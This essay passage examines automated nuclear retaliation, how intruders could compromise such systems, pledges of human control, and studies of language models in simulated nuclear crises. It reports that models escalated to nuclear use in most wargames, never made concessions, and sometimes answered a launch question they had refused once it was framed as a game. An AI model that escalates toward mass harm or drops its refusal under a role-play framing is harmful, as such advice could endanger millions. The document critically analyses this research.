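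The 9-point difference among MPs could also be due to chance. If about 105 MPs were spread evenly over the three versions, each group had about 35 people. Two groups of that size could easily differ by up to about 23 points even if the threats had the same effect. A more refined analysis might narrow this range, but 9 points is well inside it. With 1,000 members of the public divided in the same way, the range is about 8 points, so the 13-point effect is much more convincing. In the underlying paper, Schwartz and Horowitz call the evidence for automation somewhat inconsistent across their studies. They found clearer evidence that explicit nuclear threats, automated or not, work better than ambiguous ones.

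The survey also told respondents that the system existed. A real government would have to convince its rival of this, which is the hardest part. In addition, the survey was about automating a threat to protect a conquest, and people find such threats hard to believe from a human. A threat to retaliate after a nuclear attack is already far more believable, so automation probably adds less.

Automated threats also had drawbacks for Russia. They made the British public more supportive of military spending and less supportive of nuclear disarmament than ambiguous threats did. The public also thought an automated system was more likely to cause an accidental launch, although MPs did not. The public's fear seems justified in this scenario. Sensors can measure the physical traces of a nuclear explosion, but it would be much harder for software to determine whether a few NATO aircraft near Estonia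 amounted to an intervention.

### When the automatic system is compromised

Suppose the president in the European crisis connects American sensors to software that will order the submarines to fire if it detects nuclear explosions in the United States and loses contact with him. Since intruders are already in his networks, the system could fail in several ways:

- **They block its order.** The software needs channels to the submarines just as the president does. Unless it has its own, retaliation fails for the same reason as before.
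- **They hide the explosions.** If the intruders corrupt the sensor data, the software does nothing during a real attack.
- **They cut the president's link.** The software then treats him as dead, and half of the condition for launching is met although nobody has attacked.
- **They plant a false explosion.** If they have also cut the link, the software launches.

In the example for Perimeter, the chance that both checks failed together was 1 in 100,000. If intruders have cut the link, only the sensors are left, and the chance rises to 1 in 1,000. If they can also falsify the sensor readings, the checks give no protection.

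Russia would have little reason to cause an American launch against itself. But a third party might want a war between the two countries, and malware planted for spying could cut the link by accident. Keeping the launch system off the internet would help, but Stuxnet reached Iranian equipment that wasn't connected to the internet either.

Supporters of automation can reasonably reply that if losing contact with the president brings the weapons closer to launching, blocking his orders is no longer a safe way to disarm him. Russia's exploit might start the retaliation it was supposed to prevent, and that risk could deter Russia from using it, provided Russia knew about the arrangement. But the arrangement would also make entanglement more dangerous, because a conventional attack on a shared satellite might cut the president's link by accident.

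The reply is stronger for a system that engineers built years earlier, on separate equipment with its own means of sending orders, such as Perimeter's command missile. The president has hours, and anything he improvised would have to use the networks he distrusts. Players in the wargame about hacked command systems wanted to hand the decision to algorithms anyway, though Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes* notes that they rarely explained how such a system could be built in time. Giving a few submarine captains limited authority would be quicker, and it would leave the decision to people rather than to software that intruders could reprogram.

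A simple test is whether automation prevents more nuclear launches than it causes. Suppose it would cut the chance of a Russian attack during the crisis from 2 percent to 1 percent. If a mistaken launch would be as bad as an attack, the system is worth having only if its chance of launching by mistake during the crisis is below 1 percent. A well-designed system on a sound network might pass this test, but with intruders in the network, nobody could assure the president that it did.

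### Promises of human control

Governments could agree not to build such systems. The Biden–Xi agreement of November 2024 was a step in this direction, though it is not legally binding. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution, also non-binding, urging nuclear-armed states to keep human control over command systems that use AI.

The promises are also vague. According to the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"*, keeping a human in the loop has historically meant that a person checks the information from the command system, deals with technical problems and makes the launch decision. A machine that fired missiles by itself would break that rule. Perimeter might not have broken it, if an officer in a bunker made the final choice. Pre-delegation certainly would not, and Kim could say that a prepared order was his own decision, made in advance.

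Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, calls the principle necessary but insufficient. In the association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), he complains that states haven't agreed on definitions or on any way to hold anyone to account. Meanwhile, the use of AI around the decision is growing. In a July 2026 speech, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, Kimball quotes the head of US Strategic Command, who said in March that AI and machine learning are "now integral" to the command's mission. The commander was talking about analysing data, which the pledge allows.

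It may be impossible to verify whether a state has automated its retaliation. Inspectors can count missiles, but they would need access to a state's most secret software to see whether a computer could launch them. Even if a government gave them access, it could install a different program after they left. It could also order an officer to approve whatever the computer recommended, and inspectors would see a human in control of the launch. The same secrecy makes it hard for a state to prove that its automated threat is real.

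An agreement could still discourage cheating. Schwartz and Horowitz propose bringing more nuclear-armed states into a binding treaty and having each member write the ban into its own laws. Engineers and officers would then have legal grounds to refuse to build or operate a banned system. States could also threaten sanctions against anyone their intelligence services caught developing one. In July 2026 a group of Nobel laureates, technologists and nuclear experts meeting near Rome called on governments to prevent the reckless use of AI in nuclear operations. Kimball also wants technical talks on automated "firebreaks", which would block AI-enabled actions that could lead to nuclear escalation.

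These measures would probably influence mostly states that have little need for automation anyway. A government that expects an attack on its leaders has a much stronger motive to cheat or stay out of the treaty. Schwartz and Horowitz therefore recommend that nuclear-armed states make their retaliatory forces more secure, which would reduce the temptation to automate. Washington and Seoul would hardly want to help Kim secure his forces. They could stop rehearsing attacks on the North Korean leadership, but they would then give up a threat that they think helps to deter him.

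## What do AI models recommend in nuclear crises?

Even if only a human can order a launch, the president's staff in the European crisis might use a language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text and writes answers to questions. They might ask it what Russia will do next or have it draft the options they show him. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) imagine an officer at US European Command who gives a model data on Russian troop movements and asks for ways to deter an attack. A model's list of options could affect the president's choice even if it recommended none of them, because people are less likely to refuse to launch when refusal isn't on the list.

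Such software may also move closer to nuclear command. The Pentagon is developing a joint command network in which AI organises and analyses incoming data for commanders. Integrating nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is one of five lines of effort in the plan for the network, according to Fujimoto and Benz (2026) in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*.

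Two studies from 2024 started this research. Rivera and colleagues found that all five models they tested tended to escalate simulated conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts in a US–China wargame.

### Twenty-one games between AI leaders

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play in pairs as the leaders of two nuclear-armed states, over 21 games and 329 turns. Each model played each rival six times and a copy of itself once. Payne, a professor at King's College London, was interested in the advice models give human strategists. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," he said in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026).

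One state had better technology and 1,944 warheads, and the other had a much larger army and 347 warheads. Each turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted the other's move. It then announced an intended move and chose its actual move, which could be different. Neither model saw the other's choice until both had moved.

The models chose from 30 actions. Payne gave each action a value, which the models did not see.

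| Value | Actions |
|---|---|
| −95 to −5 | Eight concessions, from complete surrender to symbolic gestures |
| 0 | All forces return to their positions before the crisis |
| 3 to 100 | Eleven diplomatic, economic and conventional military steps |
| 125 to 350 | Nuclear warnings, deployments, a test explosion, a threat to enemy forces |
| 450 to 725 | One or more limited nuclear strikes |
| 850 and 950 | Threats to destroy enemy cities |
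| 1000 | Nuclear attack on the capital and other cities |

In 20 of the 21 games (95 percent), at least one side reached 450 or higher, which Payne counts as tactical nuclear use. In 76 percent of games, at least one side reached 850 or higher. Full strategic nuclear war occurred only three times.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached 450 or higher | 86% of games | 79% | 64% |
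| Reached 850 or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached 1000 | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Won without a deadline | 100% | 25% | 0% |
| Won with a deadline | 33% | 38% | 75% |

No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing badly. Models sometimes reduced the violence, but the most accommodating action they took was to send all forces back to their starting positions, which made up 7 percent of actions. Opponents de-escalated after only about a quarter of nuclear threats and strikes.

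### Deadlines and predictions

Nine games had no deadline and could run for up to 40 turns, while the other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. GPT-5.2 reached 450 in only one of its six games without a deadline, but in all eight with one. In one of those eight, a contest over mineral deposits, it was behind on the last turn, and its written reasoning described nuclear use as extremely dangerous but the alternative as certain defeat. Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's training to avoid harmful answers gave it a high threshold for escalation rather than a prohibition, though he could not examine that training.

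The games with deadlines also had more alarming scenarios, so time pressure may not explain the whole change. In the scenario closest to the European crisis, the briefing told the models that the enemy might launch within hours and that failing to act first meant "certain destruction". In Ellsberg's terms, this put the chance of an attack close to 1 and made waiting the worst option. Gemini chose strategic nuclear war on the fourth turn of one such game. In another, Claude noticed that the same briefing rated the intelligence as only moderately reliable. It began by sending its forces back to their starting positions and went on to win the game.

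A staff might also want a model to predict Russian moves. Claude's predictions were within 50 points of the opponent's action 66 percent of the time, GPT-5.2's 59 percent and Gemini's 51 percent. But between 6 and 11 percent of predictions were at least 200 points too low, and some of these came just before a nuclear attack, when a president would most need an accurate forecast. Gemini twice dismissed GPT-5.2's warnings because GPT-5.2 had so often held back.

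### Behind the 95 percent

King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) reports that both sides made nuclear signals in 95 percent of games and that at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent. The second figure also includes the two threats to destroy cities, because their values are above 450. Payne mentions three occasions when a model made such a threat although nobody had used a nuclear weapon. If these were in three different games and nobody used one later, the share of games with actual nuclear use would be 17 of 21, or 81 percent.

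Long games also give models many chances to use nuclear weapons. The two players together made about 31 choices per game. If each choice independently had a 10 percent chance of reaching level 450, 96 percent of games would reach it at least once. A critic of the study notes in *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* that even the most aggressive model reached that level in at most 11 percent of its actions.

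The same critic objects to the way Payne simulated accidents. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, the game had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps higher, never lower. Accidents caused two of the three strategic wars, both after GPT-5.2 had chosen something less extreme. Only Gemini chose strategic war deliberately.

The rules also rewarded escalation. The side that took the more escalatory action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Concessions therefore usually brought a model closer to losing, while the millions of deaths from a nuclear strike did not count against it. In several scenarios, Payne also warned the models that backing down would encourage other rivals. The game gave the models few reasons to concede, although their refusal is still striking because they could not see the numerical values and some were losing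 anyway.

### Does credibility speed up a conflict?

Payne concludes that conflict accelerated when each side found the other's threats highly credible, although one would normally expect such threats to deter both. In his account, each side may respond to a believable threat by escalating further. His evidence is the three games in which a model played a copy of itself.

| Model playing itself | Credibility | First nuclear step | Length of game |
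|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | High on both sides | Turn 4 | 7 turns |
| GPT-5.2 | High on both sides | Turn 6 | 40 turns |
| Gemini | Low on both sides | Turn 1 | 9 turns |

Only the Claude game fits the claim. The two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other highly credible, but neither went beyond announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. The copies of Gemini trusted each other least and took a nuclear step soonest. Claude and GPT-5.2 also played different scenarios, one about a rising power and one about an alliance, which could explain why one game escalated and the other didn't.

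Payne measures credibility largely by whether a model does what it says, but deterrence depends on whether the enemy believes a threat. In the games without deadlines, GPT-5.2 became credible by promising restraint and then showing it, and its opponents concluded that they could safely attack. This supports the narrower claim that a reputation for restraint can invite aggression when the rules reward whoever escalates further. The result gives the president little reason to make his threat to retaliate less believable.

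### A benchmark with no right answers

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked models for single recommendations instead of having them play a game. Two experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control, stopping other states' nuclear programmes and acquiring nuclear weapons. The researchers varied the country the model was advising and added sentences that raised the pressure, which produced 9,514 prompts. They gave each prompt to eight models, five times each.

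In the escalation scenarios, the models could recommend no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force. The researchers did not define a correct answer. Their main score is the share of recommendations to threaten or use nuclear weapons, with every scenario weighted equally.

That share ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these recommendations were threats. Gemini recommended actual nuclear use most often, at 1.9 percent of the time, and Claude never did. Gemini was also the most likely to recommend no escalation. Claude's restraint in crises did not carry over to arms control, where it refused to cooperate more often than five of the other seven models.

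The models' answers were often inconsistent. When a model was asked the same escalation question five times, all five answers agreed for only 43 percent of questions. The figure ranged from 25 percent for DeepSeek to 72 percent for Gemini. For 24 percent of questions, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others.

Relying on a single answer can be misleading. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five, a staff officer who asks once will probably not see that recommendation, but one who asks five times has a 67 percent chance of seeing it at least once. An adviser who already wanted a nuclear threat could keep asking until the model recommended one, then show the president only that answer.

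The recommendations varied widely depending on which country the models were advising. On average, they recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. This could reflect real differences in nuclear policy, and some answers cited such policies, including China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first. It could also reflect stereotypes in the training data. The benchmark results can't separate the two explanations, which American staff would need to do if they used a model to predict a rival's actions.

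Changes in wording mattered less. Adding that the state's survival was in danger and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible raised the share of nuclear recommendations by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 each for GPT-5.2 and GLM. The other five models showed no clear effect.

### Reducing escalation

Elbaum and Panter tested whether simple changes could make a model less aggressive. They repeated Rivera and colleagues' wargame, in which one model plays eight countries for 14 days and chooses from 27 kinds of action. Each action has a score, from −2 for steps such as peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation. They used Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, because they expected it to be hard to restrain.

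One change lowered the temperature, the setting for how randomly the model chooses words. The others added no more than about 50 words to the instructions.

| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Add a summary of research on escalation | About 5.9 | 8% |
| Ask the model to consider how to balance goals and risks | 4.61 | 28% |
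| Ask the model to consider how to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

Without any changes, the model took about six nuclear actions over ten simulations. When instructed to consider de-escalation, it took none. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature.

The results are encouraging because any staff officer could make these changes. But a model that becomes less aggressive when someone asks about de-escalation might become more aggressive when someone asks for tough options. The researchers did not measure whether the countries achieved their goals, so a model that gave in to every demand would have scored very well. Lowering the temperature makes answers more consistent without making them more accurate.

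Asking a model to think before it acts may not be enough to prevent escalation, either. Payne's models assessed the situation before every move and still escalated. An experiment in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) suggests that such an instruction can even make a launch more likely. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.6 advised a nuclear-armed country that was already winning against an opponent with no nuclear weapons. The model launched a nuclear strike in 40 percent of runs. When told to write out all its analysis in English, it launched in 93 percent. When told to write the analysis in Japanese, with the rest of the prompt still in English, it launched in 37 percent.

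### Is it the model or the game?

Jensen, Payne and Touchent all tested GPT-5.2, which makes it possible to see how much the task matters.

| What GPT-5.2 had to do | How often it chose nuclear use |
|---|---|
| Lead a state for up to 40 turns | Reached 450 in 1 of 6 games |
| Lead a state with a deadline of 12 to 20 turns | Reached 450 in 8 of 8 games |
| Recommend one of five actions in a crisis | Under 2% of answers |
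| Choose the final move against a state that cannot retaliate | 93–100% of runs |

Touchent wrote the last task so that launching always guaranteed victory and told the model that its leaders expected it to win. The instructions did not mention civilians or morality. Launching is the obvious move in a game with those rules, so this result is little evidence of whether GPT-5.2 would advise a president to launch against a real country.

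Several of the nine models, especially Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when Touchent asked directly whether to launch, but took part once he presented the decision as a game. This is good evidence that playing a role changes how models respond. The refusals are only partly reassuring, because an officer could easily present a real crisis as one of the games or exercises that military staffs already run.

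An informal test by two analysts at the Livermore laboratory also suggests that a simulation's rules affect whether AI models escalate. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. In the first two versions, the players set their own goals and avoided war. In the third, the analysts told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) puts more emphasis on the training data, which contains far more writing about coercion and nuclear strategy than about de-escalation.

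Both explanations could be partly right. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their players described moves in their own words instead of choosing from a list. They propose running a few hundred games with one model, changing only the goals or how it chooses moves. In the benchmark, models that were allowed to reject all five escalation options did so in 12 of 64 answers. They mostly suggested combinations, such as diplomacy backed by pressure, so a fixed list probably makes some advice look simpler.

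Comparisons with people are difficult for similar reasons. In the wargame about hacked command systems, 9 percent of human teams used nuclear weapons during the invasion, but each team wrote only one plan for the invasion and gained no points for escalating. The benchmark's rate of under 2 percent is per choice. At 2 percent per choice, 47 percent of games with 31 independent choices would involve nuclear use. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) compared people and models more directly by giving them the same list of actions in a crisis over Taiwan. In the first round, the people playing the United States chose to sail warships through the Taiwan Strait. Some models chose the same, and others chose military exercises with allies.

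Newer models have also replaced all three that Payne tested, and a military system with its own instructions and secret documents might behave differently from any of them. The exact rates are therefore a poor guide to what a president's staff would see today. The models' inconsistency and sensitivity to instructions are better reasons for caution, because both appeared in several studies with different models and a staff can easily test for them.

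### Finding paths that planners miss

AI models might help planners notice how a crisis could escalate, even if their advice is unreliable. In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, Leo Keay argues for using models to explore possible paths to nuclear war rather than to predict which one will happen. Planners have few real nuclear crises to study and can run only a few wargames with people, whereas a model can play a scenario hundreds of times. Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, also wants the Pentagon to use language models to understand escalation while keeping humans in charge of launches.

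Keay provided an AI model with military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from wargames, then had it play through wars involving the United States and China, one of which also involved Russia. Sides tended to use nuclear weapons when they were about to lose the conventional war in the region, well before their own survival was in danger. Nuclear use usually stayed limited, and few wars ended in a clear victory. This would give the president's staff reason to worry about a Russian army close to defeat in Europe, even if Moscow was safe.

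Keay reached similar conclusions from exercises with people, which gives the result some support. But he also chose what the model read and how it weighed escalation against restraint, so the agreement may partly reflect his own assumptions.

Models may be better at comparing conditions than at estimating how likely war is. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) found that four models differed greatly in how often they went to war, but that changes to the game shifted their behaviour in the same direction. In Payne's study, however, deadlines made GPT-5.2 far more aggressive but hardly changed the average behaviour of Claude or Gemini. A planner would therefore want to see an effect in several models before relying on it.

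A modest version of the idea is to use simulations only as a source of warnings. *The RAND Ontological Model for Assessing Nuclear Crisis Escalation Risk (ROMANCER)*, by Geist, Goldfeld and colleagues, describes a prototype that simulates the people and organisations making decisions in a crisis. They designed it to flag strategies that are riskier than they seem, not to find good ones. A language model could give similar warnings, for instance that sending up the command aircraft on the same day as a planned bomber exercise could look like preparation for an attack. Officers can check such a warning against the schedule without trusting the model's judgement about anything else.

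They would also have to look for options the model leaves out. Kennedy and Khrushchev each made concessions to end the Cuban missile crisis, but no model made a concession in any of Payne's 21 games.
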